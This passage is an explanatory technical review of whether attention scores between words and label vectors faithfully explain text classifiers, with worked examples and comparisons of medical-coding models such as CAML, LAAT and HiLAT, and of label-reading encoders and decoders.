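# Attention scores between words and labels as explanations of text classifiers

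## Label words, attention scores and two standards for an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to text, such as a topic to a news story, "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or diagnosis codes to a hospital note. To assign each label, many classifiers compute a score for every word in the text. Software can then highlight the words with the highest scores and present them to the user as the reason for the label. Such highlights are common in research on medical coding, which translates patient records into the standard codes that hospitals use for billing and statistics.

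*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hospital discharge summary contains the sentence "The patient was admitted with severe hypertension". The label is I10, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code for "Essential (primary) hypertension", and the highlighted word is "hypertension".

A reader can take that highlight as showing where the note records high blood pressure, or as showing which word led the program to assign I10. The next sentence of the note mentions beta-blockers and ACE inhibitors, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure. If the program had relied on the drug names and would have assigned I10 even without the word "hypertension", the highlight would still look right to a doctor, but it would be wrong about why the program assigned the code.

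The example is also easy, because "hypertension" is a label word, meaning a word in the code's official name. Medical coders, the staff who assign codes by hand, accept "HTN" as evidence for I10 too. For "Personal history of nicotine dependence" they accept "former smoker", which shares no word with the name. A classifier therefore needs to compare words and labels without relying on spelling.

### From a word to an attention weight

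The classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers then adjust each vector based on the surrounding text to produce the token's hidden vector, so "hypertension" can have a different hidden vector after "severe" than after "no history of". The label also has a vector, which training may set freely or the designers may build from the label words.

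The model can compare the two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is the raw score. As an example, suppose the three tokens "admitted with hypertension" have invented vectors of two entries each, and the label vector for I10 is (1, 2).

| Token | Hidden vector | Raw score | Cosine similarity | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
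| admitted | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.114 |
| with | (2, −1) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.042 |
| hypertension | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.844 |

The last column comes from a function called softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, which gives 2.72, 1 and 20.09, and then divides each result by their total, 23.80. The resulting attention weights are always positive and sum to one, which limits the information they carry. If all three raw scores fell by ten, the weights would stay the same. A note about a broken ankle that never mentioned blood pressure would still produce a full set of weights for I10, and some token would still have the highest weight.

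Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It ranges from minus one to one and depends only on the vectors' directions. The two measures can rank different words highest. For example, if the vector for "admitted" were (4, 0), its raw score would rise to 4 and exceed that of "hypertension", but its cosine would stay at 0.45.

Small design choices also change the weights. Before applying the softmax, transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, divide each raw score by the square root of the number of entries in the vectors (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*). With two-entry vectors, this division lowers the weight of "hypertension" from 0.84 to 0.73 but does not change the words' ranking by weight.

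The model then multiplies each hidden vector by its attention weight and adds the results, which here gives (1.04, 0.80). This weighted sum summarizes the text for one label. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAML, a coding model that uses a second set of numbers for the label to turn the summary into an output score. If these prediction weights are (1, 1) and the fixed offset is −1.2, the output score is 1.04 + 0.80 − 1.2 = 0.64. A sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from zero to one, converts this score into a probability of 0.66. CAML repeats the whole procedure for every code, using different attention weights over the same note each time, a method called label-wise attention.

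### Two kinds of classification, two thresholds

A single-label classifier picks exactly one label per text, so a higher probability for "sports" means a lower one for "politics". Medical coding is a multi-label task, in which each code gets its own yes or no. In the hospital data that Mullenbach and colleagues used for training, the average note had 1,485 tokens and about 16 of the 8,922 codes that occurred in the collection.

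Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, state the usual rule that the system assigns a code if its probability exceeds a set value, called the decision threshold. Codes differ in how common they are and in how serious a mistake is, yet many studies fix the threshold at 0.5 without giving a reason, as Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) complain in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows*.

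A separate rule, the highlight threshold, determines which tokens the user sees in colour. Li and colleagues highlight a fixed number or percentage of tokens, choosing those with the highest attention weights. Beckh and colleagues set a minimum score, which they choose on documents held back from training and also call a "decision threshold". In the three-token example, raising the threshold for assigning codes from 0.5 to 0.7 would remove the code I10 without changing any attention weight. A system that uses a minimum score for highlights can assign a code and highlight nothing, while one that highlights a fixed number of tokens can do so for any code, even one to which it gives a probability of 0.01.

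### Faithfulness and plausibility

Readers can take a highlight as evidence about the patient or as a report on the program, and the two uses call for different standards. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking experts, or by checking the overlap with evidence spans, the stretches of text that a person has marked as supporting a label. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither method works for faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner workings would not need the explanation, and when the model is wrong, a faithful explanation may well look wrong too.

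An experiment by Mullenbach and colleagues contains an example of each standard being met without the other. For 100 predicted codes, a physician read text snippets selected by four methods, without being told which method had selected each, and marked the ones that adequately explained the code. One method used no classifier. It searched the note for the four words most similar to the official description of the code, and the physician marked 48 of its snippets as informative. Because this procedure doesn't depend on how any model reached the code, those 48 snippets are plausible explanations of a model's decision, but there is no reason to consider them faithful.

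Another method used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word one weight per code and adds up the weights of the words in the note. Its snippet was the four consecutive words with the largest total weight. Those words' weights are part of the sum that produced the score, so the snippet is close to faithful by construction, though it leaves out the rest of the note. The physician marked only 41 of these snippets as informative and left at least four in ten unmarked. Many snippets therefore showed accurately what contributed to the model's score but did not convince the physician.

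CAML's attention weights scored 46, against 48 for the description search. The difference means little with one physician and 100 codes, and the researchers helped the description search by leaving out the notes in which it found no match. But the comparison shows that a good rating from an expert cannot establish that a highlight reflects the model, because a method that uses no model can earn the same rating. Matching label words does not guarantee plausibility either. For "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", the description search returned a passage saying the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure is normal", and the physician did not accept it.

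Not everyone agrees that explanations should aim for plausibility. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility as an incentive of whoever gives the explanation, who may want to persuade, and call pursuing it an ethical issue. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which covers the explanations that large language models write for their own answers, takes the milder view that the application determines which property should come first. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps a user reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. This is useful for medical coding, where a highlight can save time without being faithful.

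### Three readings of a high score

Faithfulness also depends on what the highlight is supposed to report. Suppose a user learns that "hypertension" has an attention weight of 0.84 for I10. People interpret such a number in at least three ways.

The most modest claim is that the model "looked here". Literally, this means that the hidden vector of "hypertension" made up 84 per cent of the weighted sum, which is true by definition in the example. But the claim is about a hidden vector and only loosely about a word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that attention weights describe one point in the computation, by which time each vector may already contain information from other words. The vector at "hypertension" could contain a good deal of information from "severe", or from the drugs in the next sentence.

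A user may go further and conclude that the word supports the label. Attention weights can't show this, because softmax makes them all positive, whether a word raises or lowers the label's probability. If the prediction weights in the example were (−1, −1) instead of (1, 1), "hypertension" would keep its attention weight of 0.84 but would lower the probability of I10. Lopardo and colleagues show the same problem in a real model that classifies texts as positive or negative. They explained one of its predictions with several methods, all of which gave the word "questionable" a high score. Only LIME and gradient times input showed that the word's contribution was negative. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the text, and gradient times input combines each token's vector with the sensitivity of the output to it. The attention weights ranked "popular"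 first, unlike all the other methods.

The strongest claim is that the decision would change without this word. It holds in the example, where removing "hypertension" and leaving the other two hidden vectors unchanged lowers the probability of I10 from 0.66 to 0.45, below a decision threshold of 0.5. But suppose the note mentions "hypertension" twice, with the same vector each time. Each mention supports the label and gets an attention weight of 0.46, far above the other tokens, yet deleting one only lowers the probability from 0.67 to 0.66. This case is realistic because hospital notes are very repetitive. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that heat maps in general assume that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, though they don't endorse this assumption. It fails here because the effect of deleting one mention depends on whether the other is present.

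### Who relies on the highlights

Developers use highlights to look for errors. Bastings and Filippova find that papers on attention as explanation seldom name the intended user, but that this user is typically a developer, who needs faithfulness far more than plausibility. If a classifier has learned to assign I10 because of an irrelevant phrase, the developer needs to see that phrase, even if it makes no sense as a reason, because a plausible highlight on "hypertension" would hide the error.

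Medical coders have a different problem, which is to find the evidence for a suggested code in a record that can run to thousands of words, with more than 140,000 codes to choose from (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*). Plausibility matters most for this purpose, and it is often enough to point the coder to the right part of the page. Beckh and colleagues accordingly count a highlight as a near match if its stray words fall within ten tokens of the marked evidence. Even if highlights improved coders' work, that would not prove the highlights were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, although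 the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

Some auditors check the codes themselves, because errors cost money and, in the United States, may even count as fraud, as Gan and colleagues note. They need passages in the record that justify the code, whatever the software did. Other auditors assess the software, and for them the danger is a highlight that is convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning.

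Research on explanations in medical coding has mostly aimed to make them useful to coders. Edin and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024 and found that most studies used attention weights as explanations without trying any other method. The evaluations relied on human ratings, selected examples or overlap with evidence spans. They found no study that had measured faithfulness, although Li and colleagues say that a 2022 study by van Aken and colleagues did.

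## Classifiers that score each word against a label vector

Medical coding studies that present attention weights as explanations use several classifier designs. The design determines which label a weight belongs to, how much text contributes to it, and whether the label's name affects the score.

### LEAM: one weight per word

In *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced LEAM, which represents every word and label as a vector of 300 numbers in a single space. The word vectors start from GloVe, a public collection of vectors computed from how often words appear near each other in large amounts of text. In a test collection of Yahoo! Answers questions on ten topics, each topic's label vector starts from the GloVe vectors of the words in its name, such as "Computers & Internet". Labels without a usable name start from random numbers.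 Training then adjusts the word and label vectors together.

To classify a text, LEAM first computes the cosine similarity between every label and every word. With 10 labels and a 50-word text, this gives a matrix of 500 cosines. LEAM has no layer that adapts a word's vector to the surrounding text, so "coach" has the same cosine with "Sports" in a text about football as in one about bus travel.

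LEAM's score for a word also depends on the neighbouring words. For each label, LEAM takes the cosines of the word and of its r neighbours on either side, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up with an offset for the label. It replaces negative results with zero. Wang and colleagues suggest an r of around 50 for users who don't tune it, which makes the window about 100 words wide. The average Yahoo text has only about 53 words, according to *Label-guided Learning for Text Classification* (2020), which builds on LEAM. At that setting, the score of a word in the middle of a typical Yahoo text depends on the whole text, so the word can rank high because of words far away from it.

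Each word now has one score per label. LEAM keeps each word's largest score and applies softmax to these maxima, which gives one attention weight per word. It then uses the weights to average the word vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a probability for each label.

The table below shows the effect of taking the maximum, using invented cosines for the text "coach signs contract" and leaving out the window. The last two columns contain the weights that a separate softmax for each label would produce.

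| Word | Cosine with Sports | Cosine with Business | Larger cosine | Single weight | Weight for Sports | Weight for Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| signs | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| contract | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

"Coach" and "contract" get the same single weight, although "coach" matches Sports and "contract" matches Business. If the classifier chooses Sports, a highlight based on these weights will show "contract" as strongly as "coach", because the weights do not record which label produced each maximum.

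This loss is worse in a multi-label task. Wang and colleagues also trained LEAM to assign the 50 most common codes to hospital notes, where all the codes for a note share one set of weights. In their example note, about bleeding in early pregnancy, the highlighted words relate to health, but a coder could not tell from the colours which word belongs to which code.

LEAM labelled 77.42 per cent of the Yahoo test texts correctly. A linear version, which uses the plain cosines without the window, reached 75.22 per cent, and SWEM, which pools word vectors without any attention, reached 73.53 per cent. On the other four collections, the linear version scored slightly below SWEM, while the full version scored above it. Comparing single words with labels therefore seems to have added little outside Yahoo, and most of the gain came from the window. This is a problem for highlighting, because the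 window also makes it hard to credit a score to a single word.

The accuracy figures cover only the labels. For the highlights, Wang and colleagues showed two Yahoo questions and the one clinical note, and commented that the attention score "can correctly detect the key words", but they did not count how often it does so.

### CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD: one set of weights per label

CAML, the coding model by Mullenbach and colleagues, dates from the same year and never merges the labels. A common notation makes its steps easier to compare with those of later models. Let hⱼ be the hidden vector of token j and uₗ the vector that represents label l in the attention computation. Label l also has a vector of prediction weights, wₗ, and an offset, bₗ.

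| Step | Formula in CAML |
|---|---|
| Raw score of token j for label l | sₗⱼ = uₗ · hⱼ |
| Attention weight | aₗⱼ = exp(sₗⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₗₖ) |
| Summary of the text for label l | dₗ = Σⱼ aₗⱼ hⱼ |
| Probability of label l | pₗ = σ(wₗ · dₗ + bₗ) |

The sums run over all tokens in the note, and σ is the sigmoid function.

Separate weights for each label helped when there were many codes. Mullenbach and colleagues compared CAML with a similar network that builds one summary for all labels by taking maxima. They measured micro-F1, which combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model found, pooled over all codes. With 8,922 codes, CAML scored 0.539 and the other network 0.419. The advantage disappeared with only the 50 most common codes, where CAML scored 0.614 and the other network 0.625. LEAM scored 0.619 in the test by Wang and colleagues.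 With those 50 codes, a model could drop the separate weights without losing accuracy, but its highlights would not be specific to a code.

CAML computes its hidden vectors with a convolution, which combines the vectors of neighbouring words. In the best setting it combined ten words at a time, so each attention weight applies to a stretch of ten words.

Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text*, objected to such fixed windows. Their example is the code for "Personal history of malignant neoplasm of prostate". The evidence for it is the phrase "past medical history" together with "prostate cancer", and a list of other conditions stands between the two. Their model, LAAT, uses a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the note word by word in both directions and carries information along. It also changes the first line of the table:

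sₗⱼ = uₗ · tanh(W hⱼ)

W is a learned matrix that all labels share, and tanh maps every number to between minus one and one. The other three steps stay the same. In the best setting for the full set of codes, hⱼ has 1,024 numbers and uₗ has 512. Cosine similarity is not defined for vectors of different lengths, so a label in LAAT has no direct similarity to a hidden vector. The two can be compared only after W transforms the hidden vector, and training determines that transformation.

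*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) keeps LAAT's attention formula but replaces the LSTM with a transformer pretrained on biomedical text. These transformers typically accept at most 512 tokens, while the notes average about 2,000, so PLM-ICD cuts each note into segments, processes them separately and joins the resulting hidden vectors before computing the attention weights. One softmax covers the entire note, so a user can compare weights from different segments. However, splitting the note loses context between segments. If one segment ends with "no history of" and the next begins with "hypertension", the hidden vector for "hypertension" does not reflect the negation.

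Huang and colleagues also tested a transformer without label attention, which used a single summary of the note to predict all codes. Its micro-F1 on the 50 most common codes was 0.654, not far below LAAT's 0.715. On the full set of codes, it was only 0.409, compared with 0.575 for LAAT.

| Model | Network that produces hⱼ | Raw score | Text that hⱼ can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | Convolution | uₗ · hⱼ | Ten neighbouring words |
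| LAAT | Bidirectional LSTM | uₗ · tanh(W hⱼ) | The whole note, up to 4,000 words |
| PLM-ICD | Transformer | uₗ · tanh(W hⱼ) | One segment of the note |

A model can also combine separate weights for each label with LEAM's cosine. The classifier in *Label-guided Learning for Text Classification* gives each label five vectors, and a token's score for a label is its largest cosine with any of that label's vectors. Taking the maximum does no harm here because all five vectors belong to one label. The classifier beat LEAM on all five of LEAM's test collections, scoring 77.61 per cent to LEAM's 77.42 on Yahoo and 68.08 to 64.09 on restaurant and business reviews rated one to five stars. But it also added a bidirectional LSTM, so the separate weights may not explain the improvement.

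A softmax over cosine scores would produce faint highlights. Two cosines can differ by at most two, so one word's weight can be at most e², or about 7.4, times another's. In a text of 53 words, a word that matched the label perfectly would get only 12 per cent of the attention, even if the other 52 were perfect opposites of the label. Raw scores in CAML have no fixed limit, so a single token can take nearly all the attention. A difference in highlight strength between two models may therefore reflect their formulas more than the evidence in the text.

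### Separate vectors for attention and output

LAAT and PLM-ICD follow CAML in learning two vectors for each label, the attention vector uₗ and the output vector wₗ. Training adjusts both to make the predicted probabilities accurate, but the training objective doesn't require them to be similar. Li and colleagues describe all three models in one notation and also use different symbols for the two vectors. A highlight based on attention weights reflects only how the model uses uₗ, not wₗ.

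Mullenbach and colleagues built a variant called DR-CAML, in which a small extra network turns the official description of each code into a vector. During training, a penalty pulls the code's parameters wₗ towards that vector, so that training on other codes with similar descriptions can help with rare codes. The penalty does not act on uₗ, so the description can affect the attention weights only indirectly, through the rest of the training. The highlights of DR-CAML therefore need not favour words that resemble the description.

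LEAM also separates weighting the words from predicting the label. In its equations, the cosine similarities only set the attention weights, and a final layer with its own parameters makes the prediction. Vu and colleagues instead describe LEAM as using cosine similarity to predict the labels. Wang and colleagues did link the two steps, by rewarding the final layer during training for choosing the matching label when it receives a label vector in place of a text. This keeps each label vector in a region that the classifier associates with the right class.

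### When the score is a match with the label's meaning

The attention vectors in CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD start without any information about the label's name, so renaming I10 to "Code 7" before training would not change the attention weights. Training moves uₗ towards whatever hidden vectors help to predict the code. These may belong to "hypertension", or just as easily to a drug name or a stock phrase that one hospital uses for such patients. A high score means that the token resembles what helped to predict the code in the training data, whether or not it relates to the code's meaning.

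LEAM's scores are easier to interpret as similarity in meaning when its label vectors start from label words, since the words of the text lie in the same space. But two words with a high cosine can still differ in meaning, because GloVe places words close together when people use them in similar contexts, which can be true of opposites such as "hypertension" and "hypotension". Training also moves the label vectors away from their starting points. Wang and colleagues found that on Yahoo each trained label vector lay close to the average vector of the texts in its class. This is good evidence that the vector for "Sports" represents typical sports questions, but it doesn't show how close the vector still is to the word "sports".

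Researchers have also tried label words in medical coding, with mixed results for accuracy. The main test of using them to initialise label vectors is in *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (Liu, Perez-Concha and colleagues, 2022). Its model, HiLAT, uses LAAT's attention formula and normally starts its label vectors from random numbers. When the researchers instead started the vectors from the transformer's output for the code descriptions, micro-F1 on the 50 most common codes fell by 0.8 points from 73.5, and every other measure fell slightly. The descriptions may have added little because there were so many examples per code.

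DR-CAML does not fit that explanation well. Its descriptions raised micro-F1 from 0.614 to 0.633 on the 50 most common codes but lowered it from 0.539 to 0.529 on the full set, which includes the rare codes. Liu and colleagues also list a model by Sadoughi and colleagues that applies the descriptions to the attention layer, where they could influence highlights directly. It improved micro-F1 from 0.668 to 0.674 on the 50 codes. These effects are small and not always positive, so designers who care mainly about accuracy have no strong reason to tie label vectors to names.

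A score can therefore be called a match with the label's meaning only if the label vector stays close to the label words after training, not just at the start. The model must also compare the vector with the text in a space that both share, without a learned transformation such as W in between. In LEAM, a developer can check the first condition by listing the words nearest to each trained label vector. If the list for "Sports" contains "team" and "league", it is reasonable to say that the score measures a match with the label's meaning. If the list contains the name of a website where many of the sports questions came from, the score measures something other than that meaning. The check covers only the cosines, which the window then combines with those of neighbouring words.

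HiLAT can highlight text that has little to do with the meaning of the code it assigns. In one note, it correctly assigned the code for "Enteral infusion of concentrated nutritional substances", which means tube feeding, but highlighted passages about breathing tubes, pneumonia and antibiotics. Liu and colleagues concluded that these gave no meaningful explanation. In another note, it assigned "Severe sepsis", which the hospital's coders had not, and the highlights included the words "possible septic physiology". These words clearly relate to the label, but the model mistakenly treated a possible diagnosis as a definite one.

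### Combining scores over chunks, word pieces and heads

Users expect one score per word for each label, but many models compute scores for smaller units or in several parallel sets. The choice of how to combine these scores can change which words a user sees.

HiLAT splits each note into ten chunks of 510 tokens and discards anything beyond that. Because the discharge diagnosis usually stands near the end of a note, Liu and colleagues moved it to the front so that long notes would not lose it. Within each chunk, HiLAT computes attention weights for every label, and these sum to one. A second attention layer then gives each label a set of weights over the ten chunks, which also sum to one. The weight of a token in the whole note is the product of the two:

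weight in the note = weight within the chunk × weight of the chunk

Leaving out the chunk's weight would be a serious mistake, because the token weights within a chunk sum to one even if the chunk contains no evidence for the code. For example, a token with a weight of 0.90 in a chunk with a weight of 0.02 gets a product of 0.018. A token with a weight of 0.20 in a chunk with a weight of 0.70 gets 0.14, nearly eight times as much.

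Multiplying by the chunk weight works because HiLAT combines the chunks by a weighted average. Liu and colleagues also tried taking the maximum over the chunks for each number in the summary, which lowered micro-F1 by only 0.7 points. In that version, each number can come from a different chunk, so there is no single chunk weight to multiply by. Plain averaging would give all chunks the same weight, but it lowered micro-F1 by 8.9 points. BERT-XML, an earlier model that Huang and colleagues describe, makes a separate prediction for each chunk and keeps the highest. For such a model, a highlight should come only from the chunk with the highest prediction, since the other chunks don't affect the final probability.

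To turn token weights into word scores, HiLAT adds up the weights of all the pieces of a word and then normalises the results. The sum is easy to interpret as the share of the weighted average that came from the word's positions, but it favours words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces, which in hospital notes are often rare technical terms. If "pseudoaneurysm" consists of four pieces with a weight of 0.03 each, and "artery" is one token with a weight of 0.10, the sum ranks "pseudoaneurysm" first, with 0.12, whereas the mean would rank it far behind, with 0.03. A different tokenizer could reverse the order without any change in the medical content.

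Each HiLAT chunk also contains two special tokens that mark its boundaries and correspond to no word. The softmax includes them, so the weights on the chunk's words may sum to less than one.

A model with several attention heads computes several sets of attention weights over the same tokens in parallel, each from its own learned projections of the vectors. Each head produces its own ranking of the words for each label, so software that shows a single highlight has to merge the rankings. Liu and colleagues use "multi-head" differently, for a variant of HiLAT in which every chunk has its own token-level attention layer. That variant lowered micro-F1 by 2.2 points.

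### torchTextClassifiers

Insee, the French national statistics office, develops torchTextClassifiers as an open-source successor to fastText, a text classification library that is no longer maintained. According to Insee's presentation *Classification of business activities by machine learning* (2026), the office uses text classification to assign new companies an activity code based on their own description of what they do. People review cases where the model is too uncertain. The presentation lists explainability among the opportunities created by the change of software.

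Label attention is an option in the package. Insee's *Architecture Overview* describes a learned vector for each class, which the model compares with all tokens to produce one summary of the text per class. Insee's *Model Components* lists the settings as the number of heads, the number of classes and the length of the vectors. None of these settings takes the names of the classes, so the class vectors contain no information from the label words. In the tutorial, Insee's *Model Explainability*, the code uses names such as "Sports" only when it prints the results.

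In its last step, CAML uses a separate output vector for each label, so two labels with identical attention weights can still have different probabilities. torchTextClassifiers instead uses one output layer for all classes, so two classes with the same attention weights in every head would have the same summary and the same score. Differences between the classes must therefore come from their attention, which ties the weights more closely to the prediction than in the medical models. However, a large weight on a word still doesn't prove that the word supports the class.

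When a user requests the attention weights, the package returns an array with four dimensions: texts, heads, classes and tokens. The tutorial's example has four heads and six classes, so a text of 50 tokens has 1,200 weights, in 24 sets that each sum to one. The example code then averages over the heads, "for readability" according to a comment. This leaves 300 weights, one for each pair of token and class.

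The average hides disagreement between heads. Suppose that for one class "cleaning" gets 0.80 from one head and 0 from the other three, while "offices" gets 0.25 from all four. The averages are 0.20 and 0.25, so "offices" ranks first, although one head gave most of its weight to "cleaning". The average also counts all heads equally, regardless of how much each affects the output. The package returns each head's weights before averaging, so users can see where the heads disagree.

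The architecture page of Insee's documentation says these numbers show which tokens each class "focuses on", which is a fair description of an attention weight. The tutorial makes the stronger claim that they show "which tokens influence each class", but its example doesn't test this, for instance by removing the top tokens and classifying the text again. The tutorial also covers Captum, a tool for gradient-based scores, which can be negative when a token counts against the predicted class. It recommends Captum for one overall score per token and label attention for comparing classes, and describes label attention as faster because the weights are already available after a prediction.

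Label attention is fast, but a user cannot add it to a classifier that was trained without it. The user has to train a new classifier with a different architecture, and the attention weights then describe the new classifier rather than the old one. Captum, by contrast, works with any model in the package.

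## Classifiers that read the label words together with the text

CAML and its successors can assign only codes that appeared in their training data. Other classifiers take class names as part of their input, so a user can sort news into "sports" and "politics" and later sort emails into "refund request" and "complaint" with the same model. The label words pass through the same layers as the words of the text, and each layer computes attention weights between tokens. One word and one label therefore have many possible scores, and these scores can differ.

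### Encoders for user-defined labels

Some of these models are encoders, transformers in which every token can attend to every other token. *GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025) puts a special marker token in front of each label and joins the labels and the text into one sequence. After the last layer, the model forms one vector for each label and one for the whole text. It scores each label by comparing its vector with the text vector, using a dot product or a small neural network.

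Reading all the labels at once saves time. Going from 1 to 128 labels slowed the largest GLiClass model by less than 8 per cent, while cross-encoders, which read the text again for each label, became about 50 times slower. But the labels and the text must fit in the same input. GLiClass handles around 1,024 tokens, so the 8,922 codes in the hospital data would not fit. *The Million-Label NER* (2026), which covers a related model for finding names in text, goes back to encoding labels separately because the computation needed for joint encoding depends on the number of labels.

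*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses the GLiClass design to filter unsafe chatbot requests and replies. The smallest Opir model represents the text as the average of its tokens' vectors, according to the settings listed in its description, Knowledgator's *Opir-edge*. If a model scores a label by taking the dot product of this average and the label's vector, the score equals the average of the dot products between the label's vector and each token's vector. This gives every word a positive or negative number for every label without using attention weights. However, by the last layer each token's vector already contains information from other words and from the labels.

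Some models that take label words as input have no attention scores for individual words of the text. The model in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) compresses the text into a single vector, then feeds this vector to an encoder together with the label words. The encoder can therefore show only how much a label attends to the text as a whole. The model correctly labelled 63 per cent of the articles in a news collection it had not trained on, compared with 32 per cent for a prompted language model of similar size.

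### Label to word and word to label

In a transformer, each token has a row of attention weights over the tokens it can read, and each row sums to one. Suppose the input consists of the label words "sports" and "politics" and the text "coach resigns". Let the raw scores be the same in both directions: 2 for "sports" and "coach", 2 for "politics" and "resigns", 3 for "coach" and "resigns", 0 for the two mismatched pairs of label and word, and 1 for everything else. Softmax then gives these weights, with one row for each token that is reading:

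| Reading token | sports | politics | coach | resigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sports | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| politics | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| coach | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| resigns | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The attention weight from "sports" to "coach" is 0.53, but the weight from "coach" to "sports" is only 0.24, because "resigns" has most of the weight in the row for "coach". In a real transformer the raw scores usually differ too, because the model applies one transformation to the vector of the token that attends and another to the vector of the token it attends to.

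The row for "sports" is the closest equivalent to label-wise attention, because it describes how much each word contributes to the label's new vector. The row for "coach" describes how much each label contributes to the word's new vector. GLiClass uses both kinds of vector in its final comparison, so a highlight based only on the label's row leaves out how the label affects the word vectors.

A label's row of attention weights also covers the other labels, so adding a class can lower the weights on the words even when the text is the same. If the user adds the class "business" and its raw score with "sports" is 2, the weight from "sports" to "coach" falls from 0.53 to 0.35. Stepanov and colleagues noticed a similar effect within the labels themselves, where the attention between class names and their markers weakened as the number of labels grew. They report that further training reduced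 the problem.

Some methods combine the two directions of attention. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, score a token by the average attention it receives from all other tokens. In the example, "coach" and "resigns" would both score 0.41, about half of it from their attention to each other. These equal scores don't show the difference between 0.53 and 0.07 in the row for "sports". Yuan and colleagues score a pair of tokens by averaging the weights between them, which would give "sports" and "coach" 0.39. They designed this for inputs with two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare, where neither part is a list of labels. Keeping the directions separate is better for a highlight that should belong to one label.

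### Prompt order and the causal mask

Users can also give a large language model a list of classes and ask it to choose one. Most of these models are decoders, which process text from left to right. A rule called the causal mask sets the attention from each token to all later tokens to zero. The order of the prompt therefore decides which scores exist, as the same example shows:

| Attention | Encoder | Decoder, labels first | Decoder, text first |
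|---|---|---|---|
| From "sports" to "coach" | 0.53 | 0 | 0.67 |
| From "coach" to "sports" | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |

Many prompts list the classes first. In those prompts, the zero in the middle column results from that order and does not indicate how well "coach" fits "sports".

When the text comes first, every label has a row of attention weights over the text, but the rows are not directly comparable. "Politics" comes last, so its row also includes a weight on "sports". Its weight on "resigns" is therefore only 0.53, while the weight from "sports" to "coach" is 0.67, even though both raw scores are 2. Leaving out the weight on "sports" and rescaling the rest of the row to sum to one makes the two weights equal.

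The order also affects accuracy. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 decoders on multiple-choice reading questions, where the answer options serve as labels. The decoders answered 69.26 per cent correctly when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54 per cent when it came after them, which is about as well as they did with no passage. In encoders the gap between the two orders was only 0.02 points.

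Ok and Lee then blocked attention from the options to the passage in prompts that had the passage first. Accuracy fell to 42.46 per cent, well below the result for prompts with the options first, so the blocking probably disrupted the models in other ways too. A gentler test, repeating the options after the passage in options-first prompts, raised accuracy from 54.54 to 62.76 per cent, which supports the same explanation. For highlighting, this means that a prompt that starts with the list of classes can still produce usable label rows if it repeats the list after the text. However, the answer options in these tests are not class names, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

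If the classes appear only before the text, the last token of the prompt can still attend to both. But it has only one row of weights for all classes, so it has the same weakness as LEAM's single set of weights.

SCX's *GLiClass Model Router* is a classifier that reads the text before the labels. It chooses which language model should handle a user's request, and it is the first GLiClass model based on a decoder. It stores the conversation's vectors and scores the labels against them, so it doesn't have to process earlier messages again. The stored vectors don't depend on the labels, so words in the conversation cannot attend to labels.

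### "Label Words are Anchors" and a later test

A prompt can also contain solved examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", before the text the model should classify. This is called in-context learning. Each label word comes after the text it labels, so the model can attend from the label word to that text.

*Label Words are Anchors* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), by a different team from the one that developed LEAM, proposes that information passes through these label words in two stages. In the early layers, information moves from the examples into their label words. In the later layers, it moves from the label words to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The researchers studied GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, on four tasks, classifying sentiment, question type, news topic and emotion. They used one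 example per class and 1,000 test texts per task.

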